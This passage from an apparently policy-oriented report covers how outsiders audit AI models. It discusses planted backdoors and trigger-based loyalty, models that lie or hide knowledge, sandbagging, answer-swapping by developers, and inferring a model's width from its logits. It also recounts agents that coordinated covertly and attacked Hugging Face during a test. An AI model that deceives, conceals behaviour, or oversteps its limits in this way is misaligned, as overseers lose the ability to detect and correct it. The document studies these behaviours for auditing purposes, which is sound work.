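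The 58% figure also needs careful reading. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the milder suppression, presumably because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger suppression, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. "Black-box" here also includes methods that many APIs don't allow. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) use the term the same way in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, and they note that having a model complete a user's message is not a standard option. Auditors would need the developer to enable such options, though the developer would not have to share the weights.

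Cywiński and colleagues reached a similar ranking with a different test. They trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it. One model, for instance, gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's sex. A small language model then had to guess the secret using various tools. Prefilling the start of a confession worked best overall. Reading the activations also helped consistently, but less.

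### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who cannot get the weights may be able to get more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far one of these resources can replace another. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose an audit task, and a score for how well an auditor does it.
2. Collect many cases for which the right answer is known in advance.
3. Train a small neural network, the auditor's probe, to do the task with a fixed amount of access, a fixed number of queries and a fixed amount of computing power. The number of weights in the probe stands for computing power.
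4. Repeat this for every combination of the three resources, trying several designs of probe and keeping the best result for each combination.
5. Join the combinations that achieve the same score, as a contour line on a map joins points of the same height.

If a contour runs from "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", the auditor can trade access for queries. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the score. The scores are lower bounds, because a better method might get more from the same resources. Researchers need complete access to draw the map, so the map is meant to inform rules about audits before anyone conducts one.

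#### Fairness gaps

The simplest of the three tasks is to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, as in the loan audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The age gap in the earlier loan example was 0.08, so more queries could affect whether an auditor noticed it, while access to the internals probably would not.

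This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. It also fits Liu and Yang's clinical-network study, in which an AI auditor with a calculator did not need the weights.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that alters a language model's activations instead of its input. The test often found substantial bias where an ordinary comparison of inputs and outputs found little. But varying the inputs in a different way then exposed the bias too, so the outputs could reveal it once the queries changed. Goyal and colleagues fixed the population and the kind of gap beforehand, so their auditors could not miss a gap by choosing the wrong inputs. An auditor who does not know which inputs matter might use the internals to find them, then measure the gap with ordinary queries.

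#### Answers that the developer has swapped

In the second task, a dishonest developer tries to look fairer than it is. When the auditor submits an input, the developer returns the model's response to a different input.

The toy loan model shows why this is hard to detect. It refused an applicant with an income of $50,000, with activations of 1.0 and 0.4 and a logit of −1.0. Suppose that an auditor submits her application and the bank secretly runs another one, with an income of $100,000 and a balance of $14,000:

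0.02 × 100 + 0.1 × 14 − 2.4 = 2.0 + 1.4 − 2.4 = 1.0

If an auditor receives another person's results in place of a rejected applicant's, neither the word "approved" nor the logit will reveal the swap, since a logit of 1.0 is no more extreme than −1.0. The activations will reveal it if the auditor has learned from other queries that the applicant's income of $50,000 produces an activation of 1.0. An activation of 2.0 would then show that the results belong to someone else.

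Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, the substitute was the closest input with the opposite prediction and a logit of similar size. Auditors who saw only the predictions had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, however many queries they made and however large their probes were. On average, access to the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details that later layers discard.

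With these gains, the average is about 0.69. That is still far from reliable, but it includes auditors with very few queries or tiny probes. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model. A developer could also fake the activations, but faking several layers consistently is harder than changing one word. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by running the model herself, if she can confirm that it is the same one the bank uses.

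#### Lies by a language model

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor's probe received the question and reply, but not the system prompt.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 example transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one layer, they averaged 0.92, so adding one layer helped more than using 30 times as many transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the AUROC by at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

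These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. The average score for probes using every layer and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied under similar pressure by picking an answer it would not normally pick, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse on these other kinds of lie.

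One plausible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the traces of an instruction to lie. A model that lies without being told to may leave no such traces. This seriously limits auditors, who cannot know beforehand which kinds of lie to collect examples of and should not assume that a probe that detects familiar kinds will also detect unfamiliar ones.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. This general point is convincing, but the exact rates of exchange between the three are much less so, because two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers and the third used benchmark conversations. The rates also varied between language models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that suited one model could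 be wrong for the other.

### Narrow triggers and concealed knowledge

The loan audit and the fairness task both start with a stated suspicion. Casper and colleagues were more worried about behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Lamerton and Roger created an example by training three sizes of the open model Qwen to favour a particular politician, but only in conversations with users whose views fitted a narrow description. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of these conversations and almost never in others.

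Five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilled replies, failed to reveal the loyalty, even when the questions drew on knowledge of what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor instead knew which politician the model favoured, but not the kind of user, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones.

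The training data was more revealing. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate a random sample of 100 for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, 5 of the 7 that received the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was. These numbers are very small, and the first sample should have contained about a dozen planted conversations, so Haiku missed many. But an auditor needs only one good example to know what to investigate. However, Lamerton and Roger cite work suggesting that a careful attacker could write training data that looks harmless.

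Their result supports the premise about unusual triggers better than the four-team game does. It also suggests that training data may be the most useful thing to request. They did not test white-box tools, which might have worked as well.

Some models hide knowledge instead of a motive. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, studied models that feign ignorance of a subject, such as athletes or wars, unless the prompt contains a password. An auditor would not know which subject to ask about, so the researchers trained a classifier to detect concealment from short stories that honest and concealing models wrote on unrelated themes.

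The classifier was right about 98% of the time when a model had been trained to conceal, apparently because the training had damaged the model's writing and made it more repetitive. Its accuracy was about 63% when a hidden prompt told the model to conceal, and in those cases it usually failed on models and subjects that were new to it. It did no better than chance on prompted models with 70 billion weights or more, even after training on the same model's stories. Ten computer science students did a little better than guessing on a small model, but they seldom agreed on which stories were suspicious.

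Ashok and colleagues conclude that developers should release weights so that auditors can run a model without a hidden prompt. That would work, but less access might be enough for this problem. The developer could let the auditor see or replace the system prompt, and provide a way to confirm that no other prompt is present.

### Fine-tuning as a test

Training can also serve as a measuring instrument. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model with a hidden behaviour should learn to show it openly more easily than a model without it. The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, but lets the training adjust only a small random share of the weights it would normally adjust. She then compares the result with unrestricted training:

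recovered share = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

When training can adjust only part of a model, usually 3 to 25% of it, some models learn the behaviour and others don't. Almost any model learns it if training can adjust everything, and none does if training can adjust too little.

Kane and colleagues first tested this on five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said nobody would review their replies. They also trained a well-behaved twin of each model. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models from their twins, but limited fine-tuning distinguished all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not matching it.

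Kane and colleagues also tested the method on a fault that nobody had planted. Another group's large automated search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6 claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues adjusted 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors. These results agreed with the search, although the method used none of its prompts.

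The test is not yet a dependable audit. The auditor must already suspect a behaviour and write examples of it, and a positive result does not show what triggers the behaviour in practice. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the test is wrong. They suggest that developers could adapt existing fine-tuning APIs to offer the test without handing over the weights.

### Why the results differ

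Nearly all these experiments use planted behaviours, and the planting method affects which tools find them. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, though both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so white-box tools may find planted behaviours more easily than faults that arise in ordinary training. But nobody trained GPT-4o to deny that it flattered people, so accidental faults may be easier to find by talking to the model. Experiments on planted behaviours could therefore overstate or understate how easily tools find accidental faults, and nobody yet knows which is more common.

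For some questions, the access needed depends on the model's size. Queries can cover a tiny classifier, like the clinical network, much more fully than a language model. In the study by Ashok and colleagues, larger models also left fewer traces when they followed hidden instructions. But small models are not always easier to audit. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found the loyalty just as hard to detect in Lamerton and Roger's smallest model as in one about twenty times its size.

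A tool's value also depends on who uses it. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had useful probes but could not tell when to trust their results. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of their tools. Their ranking of tools therefore partly reflects the agent they tested, and white-box tools may do better with a more capable one.

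Auditors also differ in what they know at the start. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditors what kind of secret to guess, while the AuditBench agent had to consider almost anything. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors of coding agents different context, such as a codebase, and found that this can affect what they draw out of a model. An audit report should therefore state what the auditor knew as well as what she could access.

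Casper and colleagues were right that outputs alone are a poor basis for ruling out hidden behaviour, and in the test of swapped answers the predictions alone were useless. But access beyond outputs isn't necessary for every audit. Access to the weights adds little to a well-designed measurement of a fairness gap, and several hidden behaviours were easier to find with a flexible text interface than with the activations.

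The table gives the least access that looks useful for each question. It assumes that the auditor has confirmed which model she is testing.

| Question | Least useful access | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Ordinary queries, in large numbers | The test cases are too few or miss the inputs on which the bias appears |
| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | Activations, including those near the input, or a copy the auditor can run | The false answer looks as plausible as the true one |
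| Is this reply a lie? | One hidden layer near the output, plus labelled examples | The detector has learned one kind of lie and misses others |
| Does the model have an unwanted habit that shows in many conversations? | Chat, preferably with prefilling and raw text completion | The auditor neglects the useful tool or follows a false lead |
| Does it have a behaviour with a rare, unknown trigger? | Training data | Nobody tries the trigger, or the data looks harmless |
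| Does it have a particular behaviour that the auditor already suspects but cannot trigger? | Restricted fine-tuning, with a comparison model or behaviour | The examples are too unlike the real behaviour, and error rates are unknown |
| Is a hidden prompt making it conceal knowledge? | The system prompt, or the ability to replace it | Large models leave no detectable trace in unrelated answers |
| Is it holding back an ability during tests? | Fine-tuning on a few correct answers | Harmless models improve too, which causes false alarms |

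## Giving researchers deep access without releasing the weights

Testing the loan model's suspected age feature requires access to the model's activations, and other questions require fine-tuning or training data. A developer could let outsiders read activations and fine-tune the model by giving them the weights, but it cannot take the weights back. Under structured access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and outsiders work with them through controlled channels. The developer then has to decide what each outsider may see, change, take away and publish.

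### What a developer can lose

The most obvious risk is that a copy of the weights leaks. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers with few controls on what happened to the files, and the whole model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British security think tank RUSI, cites this as its example of accidental exposure.

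A competitor can also imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Security* page also lists a September 2026 post on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Log-probabilities make imitation easier, because each reply then includes the probabilities of words the model did not output.

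Some models can be made to repeat passages from their training data, as Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed with GPT-2. The passages may contain personal details or copyrighted text. Such a leak harms the developer, but it could help a novelist prove that a company used her book.

Trade secrets include training methods, the data pipeline and the design of the computers. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass on know-how, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues.

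There is little public evidence that outside evaluators cause such losses. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by evaluators unlikely. Most of Hurel and colleagues' examples involve customers, criminals or employees. They note that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. LLaMA did leak after Meta gave researchers access, but Meta had distributed the weights themselves, which structured access avoids.

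### How outputs can reveal a model's width

Even an API that returns only numbers about the next word can give away part of a model's design. A model's width is the number of activations it carries from layer to layer for each token. In the last step, the model multiplies these activations by a fixed table of weights to get one logit per word in its vocabulary:

logits = W × h

Here h is the list of final activations, and W has one row for each word. The list h is much shorter than the list of logits.

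Suppose that a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words, and that the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three different prompts might give:

| Final activations | Logits for the four words |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (2, 5) | 2, 5, 7, −1 |

The third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second, so only two of the four numbers in each response can vary freely. More prompts will never add a third free number, because every response is computed from two activations using the same W.

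If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a width of 8,000, its full lists of logits span at most 8,000 dimensions, however many an outsider collects. With enough varied responses, they span exactly 8,000, so the outsider can find the width by counting the dimensions. Providing log-probabilities instead hides very little of this, because they are the logits minus a constant that is the same for every logit within a response, which adds at most one dimension.

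Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and others that used this kind of output to infer hidden details of commercial models, including their width. Knowing a model's width helps a competitor estimate its size, which OpenAI and Google do not publish. The width is a fairly modest secret, since knowing it is not enough to copy the model.

Developers have restricted these fields since 2024, so researchers have lost a cheap way to measure small gaps between groups and detect unannounced changes to a model. The restrictions may not need to go this far. The loan researcher needs only the log-probabilities of "approve" and "refuse". Two numbers per response span at most two dimensions, so she could not use a fixed pair of words to work out a model's width, which is several thousand. An API could return log-probabilities for a short list of words approved in advance, as long as users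 could not keep changing the list.

### Access levels and the RUSI matrix

Developers and evaluators often negotiate access without a shared vocabulary. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish between an evaluator's access to the model, information about it, and time with it. The time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

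Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels:

| Level | Model and information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

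Hurel and colleagues, in a project supported by Google, study the same problem from the security side. After three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts, they rated how far each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. The table below shows part of their matrix, with a dash where they gave no rating.

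| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

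The full matrix also covers stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. Both can make any kind of access more dangerous, and ordinary measures such as security keys and automatic expiry help against them.

The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and open to revision. They also don't account for what outsiders can already do. Queries are rated "high" for the risk of bypassing safeguards, but developers already sell queries to millions of people, so a vetted researcher with an ordinary account adds almost nothing to that risk. Before refusing a request, a developer should ask how much risk the access would add beyond what the public can already do.

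### One request, worked through both

Suppose the lender's model is closed and the researcher asks its developer for help studying the age feature. She wants to record the activations at one layer for 2,000 applications, suppress one direction while the model processes them, and see how the probability of approval changes. She also needs the system prompt, a fixed model version and four weeks.

Under the scheme by Charnock and colleagues, selected activations count as grey-box access, and the documents she needs are well within AL2. Changing the activations requires deeper access, closer to AL3. Four working weeks is at the long end of what evaluators receive. A developer that granted access only by level would have to either refuse the suppression test or give her far more access than she asked for. If she lists the model access, information and time separately, the developer can approve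 each item individually.

The suggested uses of the levels point to AL1 for a loan model because it poses little systemic risk, but she can't answer her question with AL1 access. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing dangerous capabilities, so a fairness audit needs its own rule for choosing a level.

The matrix's ratings are too severe for this request. Recording activations falls under reading internals, which is rated "high" for theft, but that row also covers weights, and she would receive none. Suppressing a direction falls under changing internals, together with fine-tuning and rewriting the weights, and is rated "high" for tampering. Hurel and colleagues describe tampering as a lasting change that affects all later users, but her change disappears when the run ends.

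Some risk remains. The length of an activation vector is the model's width, so one vector gives away the number that restrictions on log-probabilities help to hide. Someone could also suppress a feature that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The developer can deal with both by narrowing what she receives and where she may apply the change:

| Her request | Highest ratings in the matrix | A narrower version |
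|---|---|---|
| Activations for 2,000 applications | High for theft and accidental exposure | Her probe runs on the developer's servers and returns one score per application |
| Suppressing one direction | High for tampering and bypassing safeguards, among others | The developer applies the change temporarily, and only to her applications |
| The probability of approval | High for bypassing safeguards | The API returns scores for two fixed words |
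| The system prompt | Medium for bypassing safeguards and accidental exposure | She reads it under a confidentiality agreement |

The narrower version also sends out far less data. If the model has 70 billion weights stored in two bytes each, a copy takes up 140 gigabytes. If each activation vector has 8,192 values, the vectors for 2,000 applications take up about 33 megabytes, and 2,000 probe scores take up only a few kilobytes. A limit on outgoing data could therefore block a copy of the weights without interfering with the audit.

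### Ways of keeping control

Some developers sort users into tiers by trust. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, checks the identity of security specialists before giving them more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues point out that the programme does not cover other kinds of evaluation, so the loan researcher could not use it. Vetting also does little to prevent accidents, because a trustworthy person can still lose a password.

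Remote execution fits her request better. She writes her code and tries it on an open-weight model, then sends it to the developer, which runs it on the closed model and returns the results. But she cannot easily follow up on a surprising result, since each new idea requires another submission. She also has to trust that the developer ran her code on the right model.

A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, can help with that trust by certifying what it ran. AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage directs, used an enclave in an audit involving Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the audit. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, describes the enclave as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

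Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations. Sealed hardware barely slowed ordinary text generation in Cai and colleagues' tests, so efficiency may be a bigger problem for other tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without showing the model.

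A developer could also offer an activation-only interface, which lets researchers read or change activations but never download weights. Bucknall and Trager's research API left activations out, but the worked example suggests that a developer could offer a limited version, in which researchers submit probes and receive scores. Researchers could then repeat the loan experiment on many features without waiting for staff to inspect new code each time.

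Training data and internal documents are better suited to a secure room. An auditor could read a random sample of 100 training conversations there, as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, without taking any away. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including on-site reading rooms, escorts, screened personnel and temporary accounts. These precautions take staff time, and a developer may have few people who know how to run them. Having one employee handle all contact with the evaluators can reduce the burden.

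Most of these arrangements involve logging what the outsider does, which helps the developer notice theft. The developer can also learn from the logs what the auditor suspects, which could help it train the model to pass the tests. An independent custodian could hold the logs until the audit is over and release them earlier only if there were signs of a leak.

### Bringing evaluators to the weights

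An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. This solves part of the security problem, because the evaluator uses the company's computers and nothing has to leave the building. The evaluator can also see things that no API shows, such as how staff respond when a monitor flags a model's behaviour.

The idea gained support in 2026 partly because some failures occur long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues for access to internals because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

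GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that developers begin with three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

Earlier arrangements gave the developer much more say over the result. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, the raw chain of thought, and a version of the model without certain safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew OpenAI could have held something back.

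In September, the heads of several leading developers promised to let evaluators in. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the developer and keep full editorial control. They should have no other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on their findings.
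2. Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board.
4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be safe if they make such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

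### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with assessments by four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that specialises in models' internal features, will help to monitor and debug training. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment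 tests.

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents and company practices, with a senior employee's access | Employee-like access for six people | An agreed topic for each organisation, with selected models and records |
| Redaction | Only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Narrow redactions, with no veto over reports | Confidential information, on OpenAI's request |
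| Delay | Only for a time-limited redaction process | No power to block a report | OpenAI can request delays |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | METR's own reports | The evaluators' own reports, with limits on some material |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report. These terms come fairly close to the letter's conditions on independence and contact with the board.

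Transluce's terms with OpenAI fall short on access and redaction. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information" from the report. Nearly everything inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could use this wording to request the removal of most of the evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum's list of grounds for redaction is much narrower. Transluce may still say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

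Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most damaging restriction, because a main argument for embedding evaluators is that serious failures can occur in models the public never sees. The committee will learn of any such findings, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act on them.

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to its summary of the terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong. But remarks about problems that nobody wrote down are among the most useful things an embedded evaluator can hear, and the hardest to establish independently.

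The evaluators may also hear fewer such remarks than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

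Delaying publication is easier to justify for some findings than for others. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessments in September, which include time to fix problems before findings are published. If an evaluator finds a way to steal the weights, publishing it before OpenAI closes the gap would help thieves. If an evaluator finds that a model misleads its users, a delay mainly protects the company while users keep relying on the model.

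Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not an independent audit.

### The Hugging Face investigation

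METR's investigation of the July break-in shows how much the terms of access matter. A group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR had three researchers and six days to answer seven agreed questions, and the researchers could not query the main model involved.

In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

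Some of these findings are more secure than others. The counts need no experiments, because records can show which agents posted messages and which took part. But three people working for six days had only 18 person-days, or one for every 67 agents, so they could not have studied each agent closely.

The motive is harder to establish from records, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. With access to the model, the researchers could have rerun the test with one change, such as giving the agents the full scoring rules at the start. If the agents had attacked to learn how the test was scored, far fewer should have attacked in the rerun, and if just as many did, METR would have needed another explanation. OpenAI might have had good reason to be careful about rerunning agents that had just broken into another company, but a properly sealed copy of the test would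 have reduced the danger.

Agreeing on questions in advance helps when time is short because the company can prepare the right records. However, an investigator who finds something unexpected may have no time or permission to follow it up. METR's newer agreement with OpenAI offers more of both. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities, query saved versions of the model and run experiments. But the first phase covers only that run, so a failure in another would fall outside it.

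### Turning access into evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection that applies to all these arrangements. The article is about how to make the results useful now that developers have promised to let evaluators in. If a company announces that evaluators spent four months in its offices, that alone is not evidence of whether its models are safe. The sandbagging game in the previous section supports the objection, since auditors who could read the activations still misjudged most of the models.

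Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is organised around four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions) during internal use. Testing specific claims is better than a general inspection because everyone knows in advance what would count against each claim.

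A single clear transcript could refute it, but confirming it is much harder. Suppose that an evaluator reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no subversion. If a share p of all transcripts contained it, the chance of missing every case would be:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one transcript in 1,000 contained subversion, an evaluator who read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 5% chance of finding none. An evaluator who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one transcript in 1,000 contains subversion. If the company's models produced a million transcripts in the period sampled, up to about 1,000 of them could still contain subversion.

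Even this assumes that the evaluator recognises every case of subversion she reads. If she notices only half, the limit doubles to about one in 500. She could measure her detection rate by having a colleague plant known examples among the transcripts, much as researchers plant behaviours in auditing games. Readers could judge the evidence if her report gave the number of transcripts, how she chose them and how many of the planted examples she caught.

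The objection doesn't justify refusing access to outside researchers, because they couldn't draw the sample without internal transcripts. Access is most useful when the evaluator can choose what to examine, since a company that selects the transcripts can make almost any claim look true.

### A few insiders and everyone else

Embedding could also leave other researchers worse off. A developer with a dozen approved evaluators in its offices may feel less pressure to offer log-probabilities, stable versions or a safe harbour to the thousands of researchers outside. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories anticipated this and asked developers to use embedding to complement broader access for independent researchers. Transluce also says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency and oversight.

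There is no good evidence yet that such displacement is happening, since the programmes are only weeks old, but the incentives are worrying. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Chan notes that companies grant access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An embedded organisation has more to lose than an outsider with an API account, because OpenAI can decline its staff, its requests and its next contract. So the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on retaliation is at least as important as its condition on access.

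The insiders also study a narrow range of questions. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These subjects are urgent, but none of the four organisations is tasked with finding out whether a loan model penalises young applicants, why a hospital chatbot withholds a dose or whether a novelist's book was in the training data. People who want those answers still depend on whatever the developer offers everyone else.

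Once a company has built a sealed environment for embedded evaluators, it could also run outside researchers' code there and limit the data that leaves. The loan researcher could then work without a desk, a company laptop or permission to talk to staff. Someone other than the developer would still need to help decide which requests to accept, because a company that chooses alone can turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass it.

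## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer that runs outsiders' code on its own servers still decides which experiments go ahead. If it published the loan model's weights instead, the researcher could run any test she liked, but so could everyone else, and the developer could not take the weights back.

### What a download contains

An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights. A fully open release adds the training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo. Full openness is rare among well-known models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

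With the published weights, the loan researcher can record every activation, suppress the suspected age feature on as many applications as she likes, and fine-tune the model. Anyone who doubts her result can repeat the experiment on the same weights years later, whereas a developer might have retired a closed model by then.

She would still not learn which training examples produced the age feature, and the developer's data summary might not help, since some open-weight models have summaries as poor as DeepSeek's. She also would not see the lender's system prompt or the filters around the model. Records of use stay with whoever runs the model, so she could not count the applicants it has refused, and often nobody can. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to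 track because no single company serves them.

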